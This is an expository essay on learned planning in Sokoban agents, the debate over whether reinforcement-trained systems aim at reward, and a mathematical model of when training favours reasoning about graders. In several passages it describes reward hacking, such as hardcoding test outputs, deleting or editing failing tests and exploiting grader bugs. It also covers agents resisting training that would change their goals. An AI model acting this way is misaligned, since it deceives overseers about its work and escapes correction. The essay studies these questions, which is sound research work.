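The networks described so far had rewards in their input, but Sokoban provides an example of planning without them. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels with a model-free policy-gradient method. They cite a 2018 follow-up by Wang's group, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, as earlier support for the idea that general recurrent networks can learn model-based behaviour, but they thought a comprehensive demonstration was missing. The training program awarded 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and subtracted 1 for each box removed and a small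 amount for every step. Training used these points to update the weights, but the networks' only input was a picture of the level.

"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" tested networks on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its best general-purpose design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), arranges its hidden state as a grid that matches the puzzle and runs several rounds of computation before each move. The DRC has no built-in simulator or search procedure, but it solved 99 per cent of test levels, compared with 84 per cent for a rival design with a built-in way to simulate future moves. It trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. Making it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute, improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent.

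Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and counted an agent as planning if it coped with new situations, learned from limited data and made good use of extra thinking time. Elaborate rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked inside the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

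Evidence of planning in a DRC comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both probes were far more accurate when they used the network's hidden state than when they used the picture of the level. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence that it forms them.

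To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then altered its hidden state, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Control patterns from random probes succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases respectively. These interventions show that the network uses this information to choose its moves, which probing alone cannot show because a probe can read information that a network never uses.

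Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the planned direction of a box produced the intended move only 49.3 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without obviously ruining the level. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked much less often, which suggests the plan is mainly about boxes.

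They also explained why the agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step lowered its score. Most of these circles began in the first five steps, and the plan improved faster during them than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it used that option in place of much of the circling. Model-free training had evidently strengthened the circling because the extra steps gave the network time to plan.

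In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the planning method from the network's weights. They found that much of the plan can be read directly from separate channels of the hidden state, each a grid of numbers covering the board. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number on a square means a box there will move right. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what those channels had stored from one step to the next reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced the rate by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

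The weights between these channels extend routes one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights therefore contain part of a model of how moves change positions, although the training algorithm never supplied one. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, making room for another. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Four other networks that the researchers trained separately had the same main components.

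### What the Sokoban plans leave out

These plans encode where boxes and the player will go, and nothing in them clearly corresponds to points. Taufeeque and colleagues see a resemblance to a value function, because targets produce positive activity along a route and obstacles produce negative activity. But the agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so a faithful estimate of reward would be lower for longer routes, and the activity along the route does not fall in this way. The agent favours short routes because the parts of the plan growing from the box and the target meet sooner on them. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

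They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The label is open to dispute. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network gives each plan a value and picks the highest. They found none, but had low confidence in that result. The later account of competing routes shows how a network could select among plans without calculating their values. Whether or not the label fits, the network's goal seems to concern boxes and targets, and points seem to have influenced it only through training.

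The network also outputs an estimate of its future reward. The training algorithm uses this estimate as a baseline for updating the weights, but a separate output determines the moves. The network can therefore represent expected reward without using it to choose moves.

Outcome devaluation for this agent would mean changing the training program to subtract points for boxes on targets. With frozen weights, the agent would behave exactly as before, because the change would not appear in the picture. A new wall would appear in the picture, and Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent changing its plan as walls appear and disappear. An agent that uses the successor representation shows the opposite pattern, adjusting to the change in reward but not to the new wall. Wang's networks can adjust to a change in reward because they receive reward as input, but the experiments don't make clear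 whether the networks predict the results of their actions or follow learned responses to past rewards.

A language model in ordinary training doesn't observe its reward either, but it could use what it has read about graders to predict a verdict and plan for it, much as the Sokoban agent predicts where a box will go. Although learned planning makes this possible, the Sokoban results don't show that a language model's plans include a predicted verdict as well as the task.

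## The argument over whether trained systems aim at reward

Although the Sokoban agent was trained with points, its plans are about boxes. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning generally works this way, with reward shaping what a system pursues without becoming the thing it pursues. His essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, opposed the common assumption that a capable enough system trained on reward will end up pursuing reward. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", which states the purpose of training but leaves open what the trained policy computes when it acts. The assumption is still easy to make, and Turner admits that he thought of reward as the trained system's target even after writing a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

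Turner uses "reward optimiser" to mean a system that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. In the Fibonacci example, such a model would prefer a broken function that scores 1 to a working function that scores 0. The definition concerns choices, so a system could meet it without representing reward internally. It is also much narrower than Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking, which includes consulting the likely tests merely to find out what the user wants. Some of the later disagreement comes from people arguing about the wider idea when Turner meant the narrower one.

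### Turner's argument from reinforcement

In Turner's example of what reward does to a learner, someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the first bite triggers reward in the brain. The brain's learning process then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", "it'll be fun to see my friends" and the routine of raising a slice to the mouth. None of these is about reward. A policy gradient works similarly, because the advantage only scales the update to whatever the policy was already doing.

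Turner's next premise is that training can't strengthen thoughts about reward in a system that doesn't yet have them. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While it does this, its network is processing rubbish, bins and floors, so the button strengthens those computations. Later the robot works out that if it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again, but that is a reason to press it only if the robot already wants such updates. The premise matters because Turner accepts that learning can strengthen thoughts about reward once they influence choices. If a diner eats pizza because they expect it to be rewarding, learning makes that expectation influence their later choices more, and enough repetition moves them towards caring about reward for its own sake.

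Turner later softened this premise. He originally claimed that agents which don't think about reward before receiving it will not become reward optimisers. In the revised essay, he allows that training might connect a prediction of reward to an action for the first time, and describes reinforcing existing reward-motivated decisions as only the most direct route to becoming a reward optimiser. He had to allow something like this, because gradient descent creates abilities as well as strengthening them. For example, an image classifier starts with random weights and learns to recognise cats.

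Turner concludes from these premises that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the trained system's goal. That conclusion is secure, though a particular training run could still produce a reward optimiser. He also predicts that reward will be at most a secondary value for systems trained in this way. Most of the serious objections are to this prediction, which requires the second premise to hold in real training runs.

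He separately claims that reward is better thought of as a schedule for building a system's habits and abilities, and that it does not express how good an outcome is. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimiser", replied that this is largely a matter of terminology. He argued that once everyone agrees that reward affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations, refusing to call it an "objective" adds no further prediction about the network.

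### Selection, exploration and the blueberry

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. This is his reply to the objection that selecting for high reward should produce systems that want it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally. Evolution selected for spreading genes but produced people who use contraception, which shows that selecting for something need not produce a desire for it. The example doesn't show how often it will.

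Another objection appeals to theorems proving that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume far more exploration than any real system could survive. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a drug on the other side of the world, however little they wanted it at first. Exploration is also limited in software. Suppose a grader has a bug that awards full marks, and the policy triggers it once in a billion attempts. A training run with ten million attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the bug, and until it does, the bug has no effect on the weights. This defence is weaker for a system that can reason about graders, because it could predict the bug before triggering it.

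Turner also thinks that intelligent systems will avoid becoming reward optimisers to protect the goals they already have. He imagines an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and then meets a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it will stay out of the maze, since a blueberry-seeker collects fewer raspberries. Jacob Cannell, commenting on *Reward is not the optimization target*, found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict the update can surely predict the reward too. He bet that EfficientZero, a planning algorithm, would go for the blueberry.

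Cannell and Turner are imagining agents that evaluate their predictions differently. Cannell's agent judges a future by the reward in it and Turner's judges it by the raspberries, so both are right about their own agent. Foresight alone doesn't determine which agent training will produce.

### Planners that consult an estimate of reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note to the essay limiting its scope to model-free policy-gradient methods. PPO and REINFORCE are the best known of these, and GRPO is a close relative. In these methods the reward scales the update and is then discarded. A tree-search planner, by contrast, uses an estimate of reward every time it acts. It does this without any training, because the programmer wrote reward into its rule for choosing actions. The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected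 reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its own reward, but doubts that real training produces anything like it.

Even a planner can aim at something other than reward. In actor-critic systems, one part chooses actions and another learns to estimate their value. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* points out that these systems usually evaluate complex plans using the learned estimate, not the true reward function. If tidy code always passed its tests during training, the estimate might assign value to tidiness, and the planner would then work towards tidy code even when that code fails the tests.

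Turner and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, have argued over whether AlphaZero is such a case. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge positions that it hasn't searched to the end. Turner holds that the whole system pursues whatever the network learned to value, which might be winning or something correlated with it, like capturing pieces. Gwern replies that further search replaces the network's guesses with actual results, so the network's errors eventually stop affecting its choice of moves. Programs of this kind will give up territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, which fits a reward that depends on winning and not on the margin.

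Gwern's position is the stronger one for Go, where the program has an exact simulator and a search can reach the end of the game. A language model has no exact simulator of its grader, so it can only guess at the criteria, and longer reasoning may just elaborate a wrong guess.

### Whether gradient descent would favour thinking about reward

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made the most direct challenge to Turner's prediction in the discussion of *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that gradient descent could find the policy "choose the actions I expect to be rewarded", and that this policy will tend to score higher than "try to complete the task" in a system that understands the world well, so training should move towards it over time.

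The advantage comes from imperfect grading. If the grader always gave the highest score to the best work, a model would gain nothing by thinking about the grader. Real graders have quirks, and Christiano thought it would take extraordinary effort to arrange a reward that perfectly matched task completion. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by considering what will make the human rate it highly. Imperfect grading weakens the reply about red objects, which depends on the other goal accompanying reward every time. If the red object is missing in 2 per cent of episodes, an agent that seeks red objects misses the reward in those episodes, and training can then favour a different goal.

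Turner objected that Christiano had explained why training *should* produce such a policy without giving a causal account of how. A network trained on mazes illustrates the kind of account he wanted. Over a batch of attempts, the updates strengthen moving right when the exit is on the right and weaken it when a wall is there. The network can fit both kinds of update only by distinguishing exits from walls, so it learns to represent them. Turner saw no similar pressure to represent the reward, which is a number stored in the training program.

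Christiano asked why the same reasoning wouldn't prevent GPT-3 from ever using the meanings of words, since it began training without any grasp of them. Turner answered that prediction training supplies an exact gradient towards the right word, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the attempts the policy happens to make. The distinction is fair, but it affects how quickly a useful computation appears more than whether it can appear.

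Turner's maze argument also counts against his position when it is applied to graders. Suppose two answers are equally correct and the grader consistently gives the longer one a higher score. The updates depend on a fact about the grader, just as the updates in the maze depend on where the exit is. A model can exploit this fact through a habit of writing long answers, or by representing what the grader scores highly and writing to match. With a single grader, the habit is enough. If training uses hundreds of graders that favor different things, and the prompt gives clues about which one is in use, the model would need a separate habit for each, while a general practice of working out what the grader scores highly would help with all of them.

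*Reward is not the optimization target* anticipates part of this. Turner notes that when training covers a broad range of tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, thoughts about reward might be useful on every task, while training strengthens each task-specific skill only on its own task. He adds that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and that concern with reward is only one motive that could lead a system to do them.

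Byrnes pointed out that regularisation, which penalises some kinds of change to a network, might favour one policy even if another earned slightly more reward. He would also have softened Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximise reward" to "the agent won't necessarily try". Christiano identified a pressure that exists whenever grading is imperfect, and Byrnes's version of the claim allows for it. Neither side estimated how strong this pressure is compared with the difficulty of learning to think about graders.

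### Reward optimisers inside model-free training

Gwern's broader objection is that the prediction doesn't hold even with the scope note. A model-free algorithm can train a network that runs its own learning process, as in the example of the switching arms. Evolution has no foresight either, yet it produced people who can plan many moves ahead in Go. The inference also fails in the other direction, because planning takes a lot of computation and a system that has solved a problem by planning can store the solution as a habit that needs less. So knowing which algorithm trained a policy isn't enough to tell what kind of policy it is.

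This is correct, and the Sokoban experiments support the part about planning. It refutes the claim that policy-gradient methods *cannot* produce a reward optimiser. It is a weaker objection to Turner's claim that the definition of these methods doesn't guarantee one, which he would maintain even if some training run did produce one. The switching-arm network also received its reward as an input, which language models normally don't.

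Seth Herd, whose background is in the neuroscience of dopamine and decision-making, expects any capable agent to plan when it makes important decisions, as people do. He therefore thinks the essay doesn't apply to the systems most worth worrying about, and that smart agents trained on reward will aim at reward unless someone carefully builds them not to.

People are a difficult case for this view because they die for one another, and most say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life of wonderful experiences. Turner takes such cases as evidence that people value the things that have brought them reward, like friends and dogs, rather than reward itself. Herd thinks people do optimise for reward, but badly. On this account, the thought of abandoning their family is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs all the pleasures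 the machine would supply. A more rational person would add up the future rewards more accurately and might well enter the machine.

These explanations predict different choices if the machine erases all memory of the family on entry, so that the person inside never feels guilt or loss. Someone who was predicting their own future reward should become more willing to enter, while someone who cares about the family should still refuse. Herd could reply that the distress of imagining the family's grief while choosing also counts as reward. But if "reward" covers whatever feeling guides the choice, everyone maximises it by definition and the claim no longer predicts anything. Not all the human evidence supports Turner, however. He concedes in a footnote that most people, unless really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Christiano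 doubts that people are much of a guide, because so much in the brain besides reinforcement learning affects what they want.

Herd is right that capable agents will plan, since planning lets a system adapt without first making every mistake. But as the Sokoban agent showed, we can't infer from this what they will plan for. Herd acknowledges that his case rests on theory, and that some trained systems will aim at reward and others won't.

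### Turner's revision after language models

In his December 2025 follow-up to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner withdraws the argument about timing. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward would have to become a system's main goal early in training or not at all, and that a system has no concept of reward that early. He was picturing a robot that starts with no knowledge. This picture fits people fairly well, since they come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system, but it doesn't fit a language model, which has already learned about rewards, graders and reward-seeking AI systems in pretraining. The model can have thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and by Turner's own reasoning, training can then strengthen them.

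The change also weakens one of his replies. When asked why an early agent wouldn't think "if putting rubbish away leads to reward, do it", he had asked why it wouldn't think the same about making the wall blue, if the room happened to be blue. This is a good answer for a robot starting from nothing. But a pretrained model has been trained on many pages about writing answers to satisfy an examiner, and very few about writing them to affect the colour of a wall. Pretraining therefore makes the thought about reward more likely than the thought about the wall, although it supplies far more thoughts about the task itself.

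Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly for reasons largely unrelated to reinforcement. Stories and essays often portray clever AI systems as seeking reward, and a model that regards itself as one might imitate them. He also expects that a developer could deliberately make a reward optimiser quite easily, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritise reward. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously, and he has published conditions under which he would consider himself wrong.

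He does not regard the many known cases of reward hacking as counterexamples. A model that hardcodes the expected outputs of a unit test has found an unintended solution, which he calls specification gaming, but it may not be aiming at the number that the training program calculates. As positive evidence, he cites an experiment in which models rarely tampered with their own reward function when given the chance. That evidence covers only part of his claim. His definition of reward optimisation also includes choosing ordinary actions because they maximise reward, and he acknowledges that nobody had reliable data on this.

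His prediction is harder to defend now than it was in 2022. The premise about timing was a reason to expect that thoughts of reward would not take hold. Without it, he relies mainly on the fact that many other goals fit the same training data and on the lack of clear counterexamples so far.

### Foresight and the treatment of the grading

People who ask whether a system "aims at reward" may be asking whether it uses foresight, or whether it treats the grading as part of the environment that its actions could change. A system can do either without the other. For a coding model, the combinations might look like this.

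| | Grading treated as fixed | Grading treated as part of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| **No foresight** | Adds a check for empty lists because such checks have tended to precede success | Deletes a failing test because deletion has tended to precede success |
| **Foresight** | Predicts that the tests include an empty list and writes code to handle it | Predicts that deleting the test would raise the score and considers doing so |

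Hardcoding the answers belongs on the left of the table because it exploits the tests without changing them. A model could do it out of habit or after predicting what the tests contain. So neither the rows nor the columns of the table separate honest work from reward hacking.

These distinctions mostly resolve the disagreement about AlphaZero. It has foresight and treats the grading as fixed, because no move on the board can alter the rule that decides who won. Gwern is right that it plans to meet the criterion its reward measures, and Turner is right that it does not aim at the stored number. Gwern's point about model-free training concerns the step from the top row to the bottom, and hardly anyone now disputes that such training can produce foresight. Herd's argument also gives good reason to expect capable systems in the bottom row, but it is less informative about which column they will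 occupy.

Christiano and Turner still have a substantial disagreement about how strongly ordinary training pushes a model towards predicting its grader instead of simply doing the task. They also disagree about a model that already plans to satisfy its tests and then discovers that it could edit them. If it had been planning for the score, it should edit the tests as soon as it sees the opportunity. If it wanted working code, it has no reason to edit them, and it might resist any training that would change that goal. The two models would look the same on every task with good tests that nobody could edit.

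Explicit planning for reward includes every case in the bottom row where a prediction about the grading guides the choice. A language model could therefore plan for reward constantly without being the kind of reward optimiser that Turner doubts will appear.

### What a written chain of thought changes

Turner's 2022 argument was about computations hidden inside a network, where it is hard to tell whether a "thought about reward" occurred. A reasoning model can write such a thought down, and training then acts on it along with the rest of the text.

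Write z for the chain of thought and a for the answer that follows it. The log-probability of the complete attempt is then

log π(z, a | s) = log π(z | s) + log π(a | s, z)

The advantage multiplies the gradients of both terms. Changing the first term affects how often the model has a given thought, and changing the second affects what the model does after that thought. If training mainly changes the first, the model may come to mention graders often but answer much as before. If training also changes the second, the model's answer can come to depend on the prediction in that thought. Turner lists four possible readings of a written remark about reward, and only one is that the model values reward as an end.

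It matters that pretrained models already have such thoughts, because the gradient that reinforces a thought depends on how often it occurs. Suppose a model thinks about the grader with probability q, and passes 80 per cent of the time when it does and 60 per cent when it doesn't. The gradient of its pass rate with respect to the log-odds of having the thought is q(1 − q) × 0.2. This is about 0.0002 if the thought occurs once in a thousand attempts and 0.032, or 160 times as large, if it occurs once in five. If the thought never occurs, the gradient is zero, as the original version of Turner's premise required. Pretraining makes q greater than zero, and a prompt that mentions tests or scoring can raise it much further.

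Chain of thought still falls well short of what AIXI or an exhaustive tree search would do. To maximise its predicted reward, a model would have to consider every possible answer, estimate the reward for each and pick the highest. In practice it samples one line of thought, which may consider two or three options before settling on one. Suppose one in a thousand of the programs a model samples exploits a flaw in the grader. A model that samples a single program will exploit the flaw 0.1 per cent of the time. A search that samples a thousand programs and keeps the one with the highest predicted score has a 63 per cent chance of including such a program, and will choose it if the predicted score reflects the flaw.

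The difference is one of degree, because a model can write out many candidates and compare them if it can reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning can also arrive at the same exploit as a search, but more slowly. Over a million training attempts, the single-sample model would find the flaw about a thousand times even if its behaviour never changed, and each success would make the exploit more likely. By the end, it might produce the exploit on nearly every attempt without ever having compared it with anything else.

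## A mathematical model of when training favours reasoning about reward

Christiano and Turner disagreed about how strongly ordinary training pushes a model towards predicting its grader, but neither quantified the pressure. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote equations for it in *Physics of RL* (2026). The equations formalise an account that Mallen and Shlegeris gave without mathematics in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025).

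### Selection among patterns of thought

In the behavioural selection model, a cognitive pattern is any computation inside a network that influences what the network does. A pattern gains influence during training to the extent that the behaviour it causes brings high reward. One way to measure influence is to disable the computation and see how much the network's action probabilities change.

Mallen and Shlegeris apply this to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. An agent that wants to pass only the correct tests misses some reward whenever a test is wrong, while an agent that wants reward misses none. An agent with several narrower motives can also get the maximum reward, if one motive covers the correct tests, another the faulty tests and a third the outputs that the reward model scores highly. Since several kinds of agent can reach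 the maximum, reward alone doesn't determine which kind training will produce. The result also depends on the network's tendencies before training, much as a Bayesian's conclusion depends on the prior as well as the evidence.

The argument for expecting the general motive is that new environments favour it. When an agent has no narrow motive suited to a new task but can tell what would score well, the update strengthens the motive that applies everywhere. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general rules of text instead of memorising each page. They also note that this might not happen if developers use only a few kinds of grader, because one narrow motive for each would then be enough. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), concedes a larger gap in the account, which leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its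 motives.

### The equations

Meinke sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, those that contain reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. Let p be the probability that an attempt contains it, s the expected reward when it does, and l the expected reward when it doesn't. The model's overall expected reward on a task is then

R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here s is the "reward-seeking skill" and l is the "local skill", called local because it may consist of tricks that work in one environment but transfer poorly to others. The difference s − l is the skill gap.

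All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the model works with their log-odds, which can take any value. Write z, x and y for the log-odds of p, s and l. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), and the same rule holds for the two skills. If training moves each log-odds along the gradient of R, then

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(s − l)

dx/dt = a · p · s(1 − s)

dy/dt = b · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

Meinke calls the constants a and b learnabilities, the speeds at which the two skills improve relative to z. The factors p and 1 − p appear because a skill improves only when the model uses it. Both skills can reach 1, so the model could in principle become perfect with or without reasoning about reward.

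### Why the starting probability matters so much

Suppose the skills stay fixed, with a success rate of 0.6 for attempts that contain reward-seeking reasoning and 0.5 for the rest. Only the first equation is left, and it becomes dz/dt = 0.1 × p(1 − p). Since 1/(p(1 − p)) equals eᶻ + 2 + e⁻ᶻ, one can integrate it exactly. Starting from log-odds z₀, the time until half of all attempts contain the reasoning is

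T = (e^(−z₀) − e^(z₀) − 2z₀) / (s − l)

If the starting probability is 1 per cent, z₀ is −4.6, the numerator is 99 − 0.01 + 9.19, or about 108, and T is about 1,080 time units. If it is 10 per cent, the numerator is 13.3 and T is about 133. Almost nine-tenths of the longer time is therefore spent getting from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

Pretraining matters because it affects how often a network thinks about its grader when reinforcement learning begins. A network that starts at one attempt in ten needs much less training to reach half than one that starts at 1 per cent. A bigger skill gap could hardly make up for the lower starting rate. To get from 1 per cent to half in 133 units, the gap would have to be 0.81, but it cannot exceed 0.5 when the model already succeeds half the time without the thought.

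The size of this effect depends on the form of the equations. Meinke compares them to replicator dynamics, which biologists use to model competing types in a population. In the standard replicator equation, the log-odds rise at the rate s − l, without the factor p(1 − p). The two transitions would then take 46 and 22 units, so a head start would only roughly halve the time. Nobody knows which form better describes the behaviour of a large network.

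In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a general version with any number of fixed policies, each with its own adjustable weight. With two policies, their equation is the one above with an extra factor of 2, which halves the times. They prove that the policies with the highest reward eventually take over, and that if several tie for the highest, any initial lead among them grows.

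Because small leads grow during training, the starting point matters even when reasoning about reward has no advantage over reasoning about the task. For example, a model might start with 10 per cent of its attempts succeeding by thinking about the task, 5 per cent succeeding by thinking about the grader, and 85 per cent failing. Both kinds of successful attempt have the same advantage, but the more common kind gets larger updates because the model samples it more often. In these equations, the 2 to 1 lead grows to about 21 to 1 by the time only 1 per cent of attempts fail.

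A policy that starts out doing well can also take a long time to switch to a behaviour that earns more reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* models a case where honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and hacks always earn 1. If hacking starts out rare, the policy learns honest work first and moves to hacking only after much more training. With small batches, some runs from the same starting point learn to hack early because they sample a few hacks by chance.

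Small batches also matter because the smooth equation assumes that every update reflects the true averages. Real training uses sampled groups, and in this model a GRPO group with no reward-seeking attempt has no effect on p. When the probability of such an attempt is 1 per cent, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain none. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a threshold of this kind in an artificial world where an agent had to learn to change course after its own failures. Whether GRPO discovered the new action depended on the expected number of groups containing a success with it. Well below the threshold the old behaviour prevailed, and near it the outcome depended on chance.

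### The race against local skill

Assuming that skills are fixed favours reward-seeking. If p is 1 per cent, attempts without the reasoning outnumber those with it by 99 to 1, so local skill gets almost all the practice. If b = 1 and l starts at 0.5, l reaches 0.6 after about 1.7 time units, while p rises only from 1 per cent to 1.001 per cent. By then reward-seeking has lost the advantage that, with fixed skills, would have made it common after 1,080 units.

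Meinke finds two ways reward-seeking can still win in a single environment. It can start with a lead in skill that local skill closes slowly, or its own skill can improve fast enough to overtake despite the lack of practice. As a commenter on the post observed, the second possibility is a useful addition to the behavioural selection model, because a motive that starts out ineffective might spread if its skill improves quickly. Thinking explicitly about reward might help a model find better strategies to try. But it might equally be worse than a narrow drive, which keeps the model's attention on the details that matter in one task.

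### What more environments could do

The central hypothesis of *Physics of RL* is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, through transfer between tasks. A model that becomes more inclined to think about the grader on one task may become somewhat more inclined to do so on others, and either skill may carry over too.

In the simplest case, there are N environments with identical starting values, and a fraction c of each update carries over to every other environment. This multiplies the learning speed by 1 + (N − 1)c. The fraction can differ between the habit of thinking about reward, skill at doing so, and local skill, and these differences determine the result. If the habit transfers but local skill doesn't, training in a hundred environments strengthens the same habit, while each local skill improves only through training in its own environment.

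In a simplified version of the race, the habit transfers completely, local skill does not transfer at all, s stays at 0.6, and l starts at 0.5 with b = 1. Dividing the equation for z by the one for y removes time. Integrating until local skill reaches 0.6 then gives the number of environments needed for p to reach one half before that point. This number is (1/p₀ − 2 − z₀)/0.081, where p₀ is the starting probability.

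| Starting probability | Time to reach one half, skills fixed | Environments needed when local skill improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,100 | 12,400 |
| 1% | 1,080 | 1,270 |
| 10% | 133 | 126 |

When p₀ is small, the 1/p₀ term dominates, so a thought that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. This relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Meinke reports the same general shape for the full model, in which the reward-seeking skill also improves, and calls it a scaling law.

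The relationship was still a straight line in a less uniform simulation. Meinke placed environments at random points in an abstract space, let transfer weaken with distance, and varied the starting values and learnabilities across environments. Three arrangements of the points gave lines with similar slopes. The absolute numbers mean little, because he rescaled each arrangement so that their thresholds matched at one setting. "Scaling law" usually refers to a regularity measured across many trained networks, whereas this one is a property of the equations.

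It also requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average, or at least to be very quick to learn, and to transfer no worse than local skill. In the simplified race, if local skill transferred as completely as reward-seeking, extra environments would speed up both by the same factor and would not change which was learned first. The number of environments is also a poor measure of diversity if they share a grader, because a few habits may then be enough for all of them.

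### Arithmetic, token costs and shared skill

A reader of *Physics of RL* considered defining reward-seeking by transfer across environments, but rejected the idea because arithmetic transfers widely too. Careful reading, debugging and checking one's work also transfer. This is a problem for the scaling argument as well as for the definition, because the argument assumes that the alternative to reward-seeking is a collection of local tricks, while much of what a language model learns on one coding task is useful on the next. To the extent that l consists of general competence, diverse training speeds up the growth of both l and reward-seeking.

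The same reader wanted the model to include a penalty for reasoning about a grader, since this uses tokens and some training recipes penalise long answers. Meinke leaves such penalties out. If we subtract a penalty k of 0.04 from the skill gap, the rise from 1 per cent takes 1,800 units instead of 1,080. More importantly, the penalty remains after local skill has caught up, so the reasoning then becomes less common. But training can also favour reward-seeking if one general method is easier for a network to learn than hundreds of separate skills.

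The least realistic assumption is that the two skills are independent, as Meinke more or less admits. Predicting that the hidden tests include an empty list doesn't help a model that can't write code to handle one. If ordinary coding practice improves both kinds of attempt, reward-seeking doesn't fall behind for lack of practice, and Meinke notes that it would then take over more easily. The commenter drew the opposite conclusion, that a strategy that only builds on local skill isn't worth the overhead, because the model could improve the local skill instead.

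Which of them is right depends on whether thinking about the grader earns any reward that local skill can't eventually earn on its own. Suppose skill is shared and knowledge of the grader adds 0.1. If both kinds of attempt can reach a perfect score, as Meinke assumes, local skill climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 13 units, after which the extra knowledge can add less and less. But if the graders differ in ways that no fixed habit can match, as in the earlier example of hundreds of graders, local skill might level off at 0.9. The gap of 0.1 then persists, and the calculation with fixed skills applies.

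Learning may also transfer in the other direction, from reasoning to automatic behaviour. A model that keeps predicting a test for empty lists may come to handle empty lists automatically. This would raise l and close the gap that first favoured the reasoning. Meinke's equations do not include this effect.

The mathematical model also treats reward-seeking as a single thing. Meinke said in reply to a comment that it leaves open whether an AI thinks about the grader's wishes, the weight update or a number in memory. It therefore doesn't distinguish between the columns of the table in the previous section.

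### Which quantities anyone has measured

*Physics of RL* contains simulations of the equations and no measurements from a language model. The nearest experiments track similar quantities for other patterns.

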